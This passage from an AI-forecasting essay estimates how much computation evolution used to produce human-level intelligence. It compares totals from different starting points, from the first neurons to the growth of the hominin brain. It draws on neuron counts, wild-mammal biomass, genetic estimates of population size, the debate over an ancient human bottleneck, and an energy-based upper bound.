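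Later brains inherited a set of parts that evolution kept modifying. In a doctoral thesis, Hervas Sotomayor compared brain cells from different vertebrates to work out what the ancestral brain contained. Much of the comparison concerns the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, from which the mammalian cortex develops. The neurons of the pallium clearly belong to the same broad families across jawed vertebrates, but it is doubtful that each type in one animal has an exact counterpart in another. A count from the first vertebrates therefore still has to include the evolution of the layered cortex of mammals and whatever that cortex made possible.

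How much a count from this date leaves out depends on how hard such a brain was to evolve. Coombs and Trestman, in *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, compared 35 traits across 17 animal lineages and found complex brains and cognition in only three: the vertebrates, the cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) and the arthropods. That suggests that evolving such a brain was uncommon but not wildly improbable. Learning from reward looks less special, because honeybees do it too, so it either predates the split between insects and vertebrates or evolved more than once.

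Of the first vertebrates' abilities, learning from reward is also the easiest for an engineer to reproduce. For decades, programs have adjusted their behaviour according to whether a result was better than predicted, and DeepMind used this kind of training for AlphaStar. It would be much harder to build a simulated swimmer that finds food, avoids danger and learns in water as cluttered as a real sea, but counting from the first vertebrates means assuming that the whole animal already exists.

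### Counting the primates

Nobody has counted the world's wild primates, but researchers have estimated their total weight. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) collected population reports for 392 species of land mammal and used a statistical model to estimate the other 4,413 in their analysis. They estimated that wild land mammals weigh about 22 million tonnes in total. Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025) lists the primates' share as 4 per cent, or about 900,000 tonnes, excluding humans.

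Estimating the number of neurons from the total weight of wild primates requires a guess about the typical primate, but two different guesses both give a total close to 10^18. If all wild primates were owl monkeys, which weigh about 1 kg and have 1.5 billion neurons each, there would be 900 million of them, with 1.3 × 10^18 neurons in total. If they were all macaques, which weigh around 7 kg and have 6.4 billion neurons each, there would be only 130 million, with 8 × 10^17 neurons in total.

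A total of a few hundred million primates also passes a rough check. *[Linkpost] The global biomass of wild mammals*, a summary of the same data, gives 55.8 billion bats and 25.9 billion rodents. According to Our World in Data, those two orders make up more than 90 per cent of mammals, which leaves fewer than about 9 billion for all other mammals, including primates.

The weights are disputed. Luca Santini and colleagues instead scaled up from local population densities, which gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that about 85 per cent of this came from ten species and that the method produces impossibly large populations. Their objection is convincing, but the estimated weight of wild mammals could still be wrong by a factor of two or more.

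A bigger problem is that the calculation needs an average over 70 million years, and today's primates are a poor guide to it. People have hunted them and cleared their forests. Our World in Data cites an estimate that the total weight of wild land mammals has fallen sevenfold in the last 50,000 years, so primates may once have been seven times as abundant. But for much of the 70 million years, primates were smaller and had smaller brains, and nobody knows how common they were. The table allows for an average between a tenth of today's figure and about nine times that figure.

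| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span (seconds) | 2.1 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Primate neurons alive at one time | 10^17 | 10^18 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Total (FLOP) | 2 × 10^35 | 7 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^38 |

The longest span uses a date of 80 million years ago for the first primates, which Deccan Herald reports, but the date hardly affects the total. The low and high totals differ by three orders of magnitude. One comes from the synapse range, which is based on humans. The other two come from the number of neurons alive, mostly because it is unclear how many primates lived in the distant past. Better fossils would improve estimates of brain size but would not help much with population size.

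These totals leave out the large recent human population. Eukaryote Writes Blog estimates that 1.07 × 10^11 humans have ever lived, with an average lifespan of 30 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, they performed about 10^35 FLOP, which is half of the low total for primates and between 1 and 2 per cent of the middle one. This computation was not part of the search, because nearly all of it took place after modern humans had evolved.

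Moving the starting point from the first vertebrates to the first primates lowers the central estimate from about 10^41 to about 10^37 FLOP. The shorter span explains less than one of those four orders of magnitude. The rest comes from leaving out fish, which together have several thousand times as many neurons as all wild primates. Almost none of those fish were ancestors of primates, so the drop doesn't measure how much easier the later stretch of evolution was.

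### A brain that can grow

A count from the first primates takes as given a small tree-living mammal with a layered cortex. The case for starting this late depends on the claim that the first primates were the last human ancestors to acquire a new brain design, and that evolution has only enlarged the brain since.

The evidence for it comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found a better way to count brain cells. The usual method was to count the cells in thin slices and extrapolate, which works badly because some parts of the brain are far denser than others. Herculano-Houzel instead dissolved the tissue, which breaks down the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei intact and evenly mixed in liquid. A stain marks the nuclei that belong to neurons, and counting those in a few drops is enough to work out the total.

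With her colleagues she counted the brains of six rodent species in 2006 and six primate species in 2007. In both groups brain mass M and the number of neurons N follow a power law,

M = k × N^a

where k is a constant for the group. For rodents the exponent a is about 1.6, and for primates it is close to 1. In a rodent, ten times as many neurons means a brain about 35 times as heavy, because the average neuron grows along with the brain. In a primate the same increase takes a brain only about 11 times as heavy.

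| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 170 million |
| Capybara | 76 g | 1.6 billion | 21 million |
| Marmoset | 8 g | 0.64 billion | 82 million |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 73 million |
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 57 million |

The capybara, the largest living rodent, has a brain almost as heavy as a macaque's but only a quarter as many neurons. The gap is much smaller between species with small brains. The grey mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates, and the rat both have brains of about 1.8 g, with roughly 250 million neurons in the lemur's and 200 million in the rat's. So if the first primates were that small, they probably didn't have many more neurons than other small mammals. Their advantage was that their descendants could evolve large brains without a drop in neuron density.

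The human figure comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, whose title describes the human brain as "an isometrically scaled-up primate brain", meaning one enlarged in proportion. They found about 86 billion neurons, close to the roughly 93 billion that the primate rule predicts for a brain of that size, so by this measure the human brain is unusual only in its size. A rodent brain of the same weight, 1.5 kg, would have only about 12 billion neurons, and a rodent with 86 billion would need a brain of about 35 kg.

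Later counts support the idea that the change happened in the primate line. The number of neurons in the cortex follows roughly the same rule in rodents, hoofed mammals and the group that includes elephants, so their common ancestor probably followed it too. Primates departed from it by packing their neurons more densely. Birds evolved dense packing separately, but among the ancestors of humans it seems to date from about the start of the primates.

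Cotra also notes that mice and humans have genomes of essentially the same length, even though the human brain has a thousand times as many neurons. This is weak evidence by itself, because most of the genome has nothing to do with brains and a few changed letters can matter a great deal, but it does show that a much larger brain can evolve without a longer genome.

If the claim is right, the primate total would overstate the work left for an engineer who already has a design that works at any size. Evolution needed 70 million years and perhaps 10^37 FLOP to turn a small primate brain into a human one, but the engineer could just build a bigger version. Most of the invention would have happened before the first primates, and this count leaves that period out.

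### What neuron counts miss

In 2014 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. If more neurons meant more intelligence, elephants should be well ahead of us. Herculano-Houzel explains this by noting that about 98 per cent of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement and may be so large in elephants because of the trunk. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in ours.

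This answer is reasonable, since damage to the cortex affects reasoning and language far more than damage to the cerebellum does. But it weakens the argument, because it excludes the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion of the famous 86 billion neurons in the human brain. The argument then has to rest on the 16 billion neurons in the cortex.

Whales are a problem for that number too. In 2014 another group, using the older method of counting in slices, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human figure. The rule for hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives, predicts far fewer, so the older method may have produced an overestimate. If the count is right, either pilot whales are cleverer than anyone has shown or a large number of cortical neurons isn't enough for human-like intelligence.

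A rule of this kind also has limits. The original primate line is based on six species, often with one or two animals each, and the human figure is based on four men aged 50 to 71. On a graph that runs from less than 10 g to 1,500 g, a brain can differ from its predicted number by a quarter and still seem to lie on the line. More importantly, a neuron count doesn't show how the neurons are connected, just as two computers with the same number of transistors can have very different designs.

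Some changes since the first primates look like more than growth. The neocortex covered about a fifth of the average mammal brain's surface 60 million years ago and covers about half today. In some primates of the last 10 million years, it has covered as much as 80 per cent. Humans also have extra copies of the gene *SRGAP2*. When researchers put one of the human copies into mice, the animals' synapses matured more slowly and ended up more densely spaced, which resembles the difference between human neurons and those of other mammals. A change like this would affect an estimate based on synapses but not one based on a count of cells.

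None of this undermines the main finding, that human brains have about as many neurons as other primate brains would at the same size. But this rule only relates the number of neurons to brain size. It fits both a person and a gorilla, which can weigh twice as much but has a brain about a third as heavy. It doesn't explain why one line of apes tripled its brain size while the others did not, or why only that line learned to talk.

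## Counting from the growth of the hominin brain

A count that starts with the hominins covers only the period in which one line of apes tripled its brain size and learned to talk. It gives about 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP, at least a million times less than Cotra's total for all animals. This is the smallest of the estimates and assumes the most, because the search starts from an ape that has already evolved.

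### From an ape's brain to a human's

Human ancestors split from the chimpanzee line 6 to 7 million years ago. Their brains stayed close to the size of an ape's, around 450 cubic centimetres (cc), for about four million years. Nearly all the growth to today's average of about 1,350 cc came later. Primate brains gain neurons roughly in proportion to their size, so a 450 cc brain should perform about a third of a human brain's 10^15 FLOP/s. The table uses 6.5 million years ago for the split, 2.4 million years ago for the start of the growth, and an average of 900 cc for the growing brain.

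| Stretch | Seconds | FLOP/s per brain | Total with 10^5 hominins (FLOP) | Total with 10^6 hominins (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape-sized brains | 1.3 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^34 |
| Growing brains | 7.6 × 10^13 | 6.7 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^33 | 5 × 10^34 |
| Whole span | 2.1 × 10^14 | | 9 × 10^33 | 9 × 10^34 |

Someone who counts only the growth of the brain can therefore use the second row, which is a little over half of the hominin total. Moving the start of that period to 2 or 3 million years ago changes the result by at most about a quarter. At 10^25 FLOP/s, Cotra's nematodes perform as much computation as the whole hominin total in 30 to 300 years.

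The middle of this range, 3 × 10^34, is about 200 times lower than the middle estimate for all primates. The shorter span accounts for a factor of eleven, and the small number of hominins accounts for the rest. The true gap is probably wider, because a figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain implies nearly 12,000 synapses per neuron, while the middle estimate for primates used 3,000. Using 3,000 here too would make the hominin totals four times lower.

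### How many hominins there were

Fossils are too rare to show how many hominins were alive at one time, so the estimates come from the DNA of living people. They are estimates of effective population size (N_e), which is the number of breeding individuals that an idealised population, with random mating and a constant size, would need to show the same genetic variation as the real one.

In such a population there are 2N_e copies of each gene, since everyone carries two. The chance that two copies came from the same copy in the previous generation is 1 in 2N_e, so their lines of descent meet, on average, 2N_e generations back. Each line picks up mutations at a rate μ per letter of DNA per generation, and there are two lines, which gives

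differences per letter = 2 × 2N_e × μ = 4N_e μ

Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, use a value of 0.0008 for the left-hand side, close to the average across human populations, and simulate with a mutation rate of 1.25 × 10^-8. Those figures imply

N_e = 0.0008 / (4 × 1.25 × 10^-8) = 16,000

That long-run average hides a good deal of change. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) fits the ages of human gene variants with an effective population size of 100,000 until about 980,000 years ago and 10,000 since.

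A census gives a larger number because it counts everyone alive. Children and old people don't breed, and some adults leave many surviving children while others leave none. Biologists often use a ratio of about ten to one for wild animals, though it varies a lot between species. Applying that ratio to the 2010 figures gives a million hominins before the change and 100,000 after it, the two population sizes in the table.

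Genetic figures may also be too low for this purpose because populations rise and fall. The long-run effective size of such a population is close to the harmonic mean of its sizes, which gives the small values most of the weight, but the amount of computation depends on the average number alive. If a population numbers a million in nine generations out of ten and ten thousand in the tenth, the harmonic mean is about 92,000, while the average number alive is about 900,000.

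Separation between groups has the opposite effect, making a population look larger than it was, because two lines of descent can't meet while they are in different populations. Cousins and colleagues note that for any history of changing size in a single mixed population, there is another with constant sizes and a split that produces exactly the same pattern of meeting times. Their method also uses how meeting times change along the genome. On that evidence, the ancestors of living people split into two populations about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago, with one contributing roughly 80 per cent of our ancestry and the other 20. If so, some of the apparent rises and falls in population size in earlier work were not changes in the number of people.

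### The disputed bottleneck

In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used the genomes of 3,154 living people to infer the size of the ancestral population. They inferred that about 930,000 years ago its effective size fell from about 98,000 to 1,280, stayed there for 117,000 years and then recovered to between 20,000 and 27,000.

The population crash of almost 99 per cent has very little effect on the estimate, because the bottleneck covers less than 2 per cent of the span. Even if no hominins had been alive during those 117,000 years, the total would fall by less than 3 per cent. If the full population history inferred by Hu and colleagues is correct, and ten individuals were alive for each breeding one, the total is about 7 × 10^34 FLOP, of which the bottleneck years supply only 3 × 10^31. The smaller population afterwards has a larger effect,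 lowering the total by about a fifth.

The effect is probably smaller still if the count includes every hominin and not just our ancestors. The archaeologist Nick Ashton and the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer, quoted by Popular Archaeology, thought that various kinds of humans were probably widespread inside and outside Africa at the time. If so, whatever caused the crash must have had a limited or short-lived effect on the other lineages.

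There is also a fair chance that the crash never happened. Hu and colleagues used FitCoal, a program that works from the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many genetic variants appear in one of the sampled chromosomes, how many in two, and so on. Old changes in population size affect this tally, but very different histories can produce almost the same one.

FitCoal detected the bottleneck in all 10 African populations but, at first, in none of the 40 others. This difference is odd because the two groups shared their ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago. Hu and colleagues attributed it to the later migration out of Africa, which hid the signal in their simulations. An extended analysis then found a similar crash in the non-African populations.

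Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, used the program mushi to find a history with only a mild decline whose spectrum closely resembled the one Hu and colleagues' bottleneck would produce. When they ran FitCoal on the spectrum of the mild history, the result was a sharp bottleneck. Two programs that use whole sequences recovered roughly the right history from simulated genomes. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that the bottleneck model fits the real data worse than a similar model without one.

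Members of the original team have since replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They checked both programs against a benchmark of ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories of the spectrum, and mushi was much less accurate. When the team simulated a bottleneck, only FitCoal detected it.

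This is good evidence that FitCoal detects real bottlenecks. But the critics' complaint was that it also reports one that never happened, and the reply answers that only if mushi's inaccuracy spoiled the critics' test. Cousins and colleagues find a strong bottleneck in the population that contributed most of our ancestry, but they place it soon after the split 1.5 million years ago. The crash 900,000 years ago looks doubtful for now.

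A very small population would affect how the search worked more than how much computation it did. Natural selection can reliably favour a mutation only if its advantage is larger than about 1/(2N_e); below that, chance determines whether the mutation spreads. The threshold is 0.0025 per cent with 20,000 breeding individuals and 0.04 per cent with 1,280, so a crash would have prevented selection from reliably favouring many slightly useful changes.

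### Where the count ends

When the count starts with the growth of the hominin brain, the answer can depend on whether it stops at the first modern humans or runs to the present. This choice made no difference for the earlier starting points. The roughly 10^11 people ever born performed about 10^35 FLOP, and including it would double the high hominin total and multiply the low one by more than ten.

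Most of those people lived after farming began. If a million people were alive at any time and lived for 30 years on average, only about 10^10 would have been born between the first modern humans, some 300,000 years ago, and the first farmers. The eight billion people alive today perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, so they would perform as much computation as the entire low estimate in under 40 years.

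The argument for excluding recent people is that the human brain reached its full size before most of them were born. It has shrunk slightly in about the last ten thousand years, a decrease that *Why did the human brain size evolve* (2025) partly reproduces in a model of brain growth. People became far more capable in that time, but largely because each generation learned from the last. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* treats this kind of learning as much faster than genetic change.

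Ancient DNA suggests strong natural selection during the last 10,000 years, a subject of the Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with the geneticist David Reich, which weakens the case for ending the count at the first modern humans. But if evolution is limited by time and not by population size, as one of the interview's headings says, billions of extra people over a few thousand years added far more to the computation than to the search. It still seems best to stop at the first modern humans and to state that end date, because a figure without one could be off by a factor of ten.

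### Steady growth or jumps

The fossils give a fairly clear outline of how the brain grew. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* puts the braincase of early *Homo* at about 500 to 750 cc, that of most later *Homo erectus* at 900 to 1,150 cc and ours at about 1,350 cc. It also cites a statistical model in which the trend changes 2.1 million years ago. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, the steep rise begins somewhat earlier, with the first *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago, and earlier hominins have brains the size expected for their bodies. *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi*, which lived within the last few hundred thousand years, were exceptions to the trend and had small brains.

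On average, the hominin brain grew extremely slowly. An increase of 900 cc in 2.4 million years, at 24 years to a generation, is 0.009 cc per generation, less than a fifth of a drop of water. The growth could still have included a few sudden jumps. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) describes the view of Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, who held that no hominin species had been shown to change gradually. On their account, each species stayed much the same, and average brain size rose because the larger-brained species did better.

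Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested this with 285 skulls covering about seven million years. For each skull, they separated the average date of its species from how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. Once body size was taken into account, only the second predicted brain size, whereas only the first should have if Gould and Eldredge were right. Later members of a species had larger brains than earlier members, and the growth was faster in more recent species. Püschel and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to allow for uncertain dates, family trees and classifications.

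Their weak point is body size, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no estimate of body mass. For each of these, Püschel and colleagues drew a value at random from the range for the species, guided by date and region where they had enough specimens. Random values make it hard to detect any link between brain and body size within a species. They found none, but the link is also weak within living primate species, so the random draws are unlikely to have produced the main result.

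Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, reached a more surprising conclusion. They measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and asked which of six models best described the changes. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random step:

next value = previous value + step

The model represents drift, or change by chance, if the steps average zero, and steady selection in one direction if they don't. For the main change in the shape of the human braincase, which became higher and broader, drift received 96 per cent of the statistical support and steady selection under 4 per cent. For the braincase's overall size, the best model was stasis, in which values scatter around a fixed average.

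This is not evidence that the human brain tripled in size by accident. Hubbe and Harvati's human lineage has only six groups of skulls, and their scoring penalises a model for each extra parameter, so it favours a model with a trend only if the trend is very regular. Their measure of size also scales like a length, so a doubling of brain volume increases it by only about 26 per cent. Pooling skulls into groups removes the change within species that Püschel and colleagues relied on. A random walk can result from selection that keeps changing direction, as well as from chance.

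Both studies found little sign of long pauses broken by sudden leaps, although Hubbe and Harvati's Neanderthal results shifted towards that pattern when they left out some groups. Gradual growth is better supported, and it suggests that evolution enlarged the brain through many small changes, without depending on any single event. But braincases show only the brain's size, and the decisive change might have been in how it works.

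### The case for a recent change

No other living ape has language or science, so something that made them possible must have appeared after our lineage split from that of the chimpanzees. Several writers go further and place the important part of the search after that split.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, argued that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years. Ahuja and Schmidt report his argument and note that the common line of humans and chimpanzees split from the gorillas at about that time. Erdil used the date to argue that the evolution anchor needs no correction for luck. That argument depends on whether a hard step could fit into so short a time. His claim that all the abilities developed so recently is too strong, since gorillas and orangutans also remember, plan and learn from one another. It is more defensible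 to say that the last missing abilities came late.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from hominin evolution. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to find than the one before, progress should have slowed as brains got better. Instead, hominins went from ape-like minds to human ones in a few million years, with no sign of steeply diminishing returns to selection. Yudkowsky also suggested that brains may have grown because they were becoming better organised, which made each extra neuron useful enough to justify its high energy use.

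The acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found fits this reading, but it also fits others. Better food would have made a large brain easier to sustain, and a richer social life would have made it more useful, even if the brain's organisation had hardly changed. Yudkowsky's argument is also about the rate of progress from an ape onwards, which leaves open how hard it was for evolution to produce an ape.

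The most extreme version of the late start comes from linguistics. In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argued that the core of human language is a single operation called Merge, which combines two items into a set. Merging "the" and "apple" gives {the, apple}, and merging "ate" with that set gives {ate, {the, apple}}. Because each result can be merged again, a finite vocabulary yields an unlimited number of structured expressions.

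Berwick and Chomsky proposed that Merge came from a small change in brain wiring that began in one individual. They placed this change after modern humans appeared, which they put at about 200,000 years ago, and before people spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago. Part of their case is that Merge has no halfway version, since an operation either combines two items or it doesn't.

If they are right, even the hominin count starts far too early. Between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, 10^5 to 10^6 people performed only about 4 × 10^32 to 4 × 10^33 FLOP. But if everything depended on one lucky mutation, that total mostly reflects how long the mutation happened to take to appear.

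### Evidence for many small changes

De Boer, Thompson and colleagues tested the single-mutation idea in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020) by comparing how likely mutations of different sizes are to arise and then spread to everyone. A mutation with a large benefit is more likely to spread once it exists, but such mutations are much rarer than ones with a small benefit.

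A new mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a small fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. Suppose, as a simplification, that beneficial mutations have an average s of 1 per cent and that larger ones become exponentially rarer. A mutation worth 10 per cent is then ten times as likely to spread as one worth 1 per cent, but about 8,000 times less likely to arise, which makes it about 800 times less likely to arise and spread. Ten mutations worth 1 per cent each would bring roughly the same benefit far sooner.

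De Boer and colleagues concluded that the most likely history is a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects. This removes one reason for believing in a single mutation, that evolution had too little time for anything else, but it doesn't show that Merge evolved in stages. The claim that Merge can't exist in partial form doesn't justify believing in a single mutation, because an operation that is simple to write down may still need many changes in the brain before a person can use it in speech.

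The date is also a problem because every living human population has language. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that the most distantly related African populations separated less than 400,000 years ago, and probably a good deal later. If some of them had already separated when the mutation arose, it would have had to spread between them until everyone had it. Interbreeding could have spread it, but this extra step makes a sudden change late in the window less plausible.

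The gene *FOXP2* matters for speech, but language did not begin with a recent change to it, although that once seemed possible. Damage to the gene causes severe speech problems, and the human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee version at two points. In 2002 geneticists reported signs that the human version had spread within the last 200,000 years. But in 2007 Krause and colleagues found the same two changes in Neanderthals, and in 2018 Atkinson and colleagues found no evidence of recent selection on the gene once they included a wider range of human populations.

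Archaeology also points to a long build-up. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old and predate the brain's main growth. Hand axes appeared about 1.7 million years ago. In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that "behavioural modernity" also developed gradually, contrary to the earlier view that people who already looked like us suddenly began to act like us. They showed that blades, pigments, long-distance trade and other supposed signs of modern behaviour appeared at different times and places in Africa over more than 200,000 years.

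Tools are only indirect evidence about minds, since people with modern brains have often used very simple tools, and grammar leaves no archaeological trace. Sterelny and Hiscock (2025), in *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity*, call it an enduring challenge to fit the archaeological record to the record of human evolution. Even so, nothing in the tools appears to result from a single mutation. Together with the gradual growth of the brain and the calculations of de Boer and colleagues, this makes many small changes a more likely explanation than one large one.

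### The ape at the start

It is easier to imagine an engineer repeating a search made of many small changes than one that depended on a freak event, which favours the hominin count. But each of those changes adjusted an existing ape. By the primate rule, a brain of 450 cc has almost 30 billion neurons. It can guide a body through trees, recognise dozens of companions and learn skills by watching them. Evolution could try variations on that brain because nearly all of it already worked, and the 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP cover only the variations.

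An engineer who wants to use the figure as a bound therefore needs to start with a system that would respond to small changes as the ape did. Modern AI hasn't followed that route. Language models got some of the products of this period without repeating its search, because they learned from text, which nobody could write until the search was over. They also became fluent without first acquiring an ape's skill at moving and handling things, which the count assumes they would already have.

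## Whose brains are counted, and in what unit

Moving the start of the count from the first neurons to the first hominins lowers the estimate from about 10^41 FLOP to about 3 × 10^34. Every total so far has been a group tally, so the drop reflects both a shorter span and a smaller set of animals. Isolating the effect of the start date requires keeping the same animals in the count throughout. A whole-fauna tally does this by including every animal alive during the span. An ancestor tally includes only the populations from which humans descend.

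### Five starts under three tallies

| Start | Span in seconds | Group tally (FLOP) | Whole-fauna tally (FLOP) | Ancestor tally (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons | 1.9 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^41 | 9 × 10^34 |
| First vertebrates | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^41 | 9 × 10^34 |
| First primates | 2.2 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^34 |
| Split from the chimpanzee line | 2.1 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^34 |
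| Growth of the hominin brain | 7.6 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^34 | 8 × 10^38 | 2 × 10^34 |

The whole-fauna column multiplies each span by 10^25 FLOP/s, Cotra's rate for the world's nematodes. Adding fish and mites might make every figure in the column a few times larger but would barely change the ratios between them. In the top row, the group is all animals with neurons, so the group and whole-fauna columns have the same figure, which Cotra rounded to 10^41. The hominin figures appear in both the group and ancestor columns because they come from the DNA of living people, which carries information only from our own ancestors. Including Neanderthals and other side branches would raise the group tally somewhat.

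Moving the start from the first neurons to the growth of the hominin brain lowers the group tally by seven orders of magnitude, the whole-fauna tally by between two and three, and the ancestor tally by less than one. Two people could agree on every date and every brain and still give totals for human evolution that differ by a factor of 70,000 if one of them included worms in the count and the other did not.

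### Where the seven orders of magnitude go

The formula multiplies the span, the number of animals and the FLOP/s per animal, so the drop in the result between two starting points is the product of three ratios. The hominin column below uses 3 × 10^5 individuals, the middle of the range from the previous section.

| Factor | First neurons | Split from the chimpanzee line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
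| Span in seconds | 1.9 × 10^16 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 90 times shorter |
| Animals alive at one time | 10^21 | 3 × 10^5 | 3 × 10^15 times fewer |
| FLOP/s per animal | 10^4 | 4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 times more |

Hominins' large brains offset most, but not all, of the reduction from counting fewer animals. The changes in the second and third rows together lower the rate of computation by a factor of about 80,000. The shorter span lowers the total by another factor of 90, so the full drop is a factor of about seven million. Roughly two of those seven orders of magnitude come from the shorter span and five from counting hominins instead of all animals. Counting all animals over the last seven million years still gives about 2 × 10^39 FLOP.

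More than half of the drop happens between the first vertebrates and the first primates, where the count loses the fish.

### Following only the human line

At any one time, the ancestors of humans were a single species or a few interbreeding ones. An ancestor tally needs the population and brain size of those ancestors at each point back to the first neurons. For recent times, population can be estimated from genetic evidence. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) uses a figure of about 10,000 breeding humans, taken from genetic work of 1998. This is consistent with the low end of the hominin count, which is 100,000 people of all ages. The DNA of living people holds little trace of populations many millions of years older, so the population figures for those times are guesses.

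Counts of living animals give a rough guide to population per species. The 25.9 billion rodents belong to about 2,500 species, an average of about ten million each. A few hundred million primates belong to about 500 species, an average of a little under a million each. Fish average about 3 × 10^10 per species, but a few very common kinds, such as bristlemouths, account for much of that, so the table uses 2 × 10^9. The population figures for early land vertebrates and the first animals with neurons are based on even less evidence.

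The table uses the brains of a nematode, a zebrafish, a land vertebrate with ten million neurons (another guess), a mouse and an owl monkey. It uses 1,000 synapses per neuron for the fish, the land vertebrate and the mouse, and 3,000 for the monkey, as in the earlier counts.

| Stretch of the human line | Million years ago | FLOP/s per animal | Animals alive at one time | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
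| First animals with neurons | 600 to 520 | 10^4 | 3 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^31 |
| Fish | 520 to 370 | 5 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^34 |
| Early land vertebrates | 370 to 200 | 10^10 | 10^8 | 5 × 10^33 |
| Small mammals | 200 to 70 | 7 × 10^10 | 10^7 | 3 × 10^33 |
| Primates before the split | 70 to 6.5 | 5 × 10^12 | 10^6 | 9 × 10^33 |
| Hominins | 6.5 to the first modern humans | 4 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^5 | 3 × 10^34 |

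The total is about 9 × 10^34 FLOP, and hominins perform nearly a third of it. On these guesses, fish contribute about half, while mammals and their descendants contribute a little over two-fifths despite their much larger brains. Fish had small brains, but there were probably a great many of them and they lasted for 150 million years. The first animals with neurons contribute very little. To match the hominins, they would have needed a population of more than 10^15 in a single species.

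The total depends mostly on how many fish are assumed. With 3 × 10^10 fish, it rises to about 7 × 10^35, nearly 30 times the hominin part. With 10^8, including all the ancestors before the hominins less than doubles the hominin part. If the hominin figure also used 3,000 synapses per neuron, and the larger fish population were assumed, moving the start from the hominins back to the first neurons would multiply the ancestor tally by about 100. The increase is therefore at most about two orders of magnitude, and more likely one or less.

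### Counting energy instead of animals

Ege Erdil, who argued that the abilities behind general intelligence are recent, also found a way to bound the computation without choosing any animals. His method treats the whole Earth as a computer with a fixed supply of energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is the Boltzmann constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, one bit takes about 3 × 10^-23 joules. The Earth takes in and radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which is enough for roughly 10^47 erasures.

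Erdil then reduced the estimate in four steps, which Ahuja and Schmidt set out. A FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three orders of magnitude. Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit, which removes another four or five. Most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution, which removes two or three more. The Earth's surface is about 300 K, not 3 K, which removes the last two. This leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil took 10^36, which makes 10^45 over a billion years. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he calls this total "sufficiently big to be safe", so he meant it as a ceiling rather than a best guess.

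The yearly figure is constant, so the total depends only on the length of the span. The 600 million years since the first neurons give 6 × 10^44 FLOP, about 250 times the 2 × 10^42 from the 2.4 million years of hominin brain growth. This is the most extreme version of counting all animals, because it also includes plants, weather and everything else. Its rate is 3 × 10^28 FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Cotra's rate for nervous systems.

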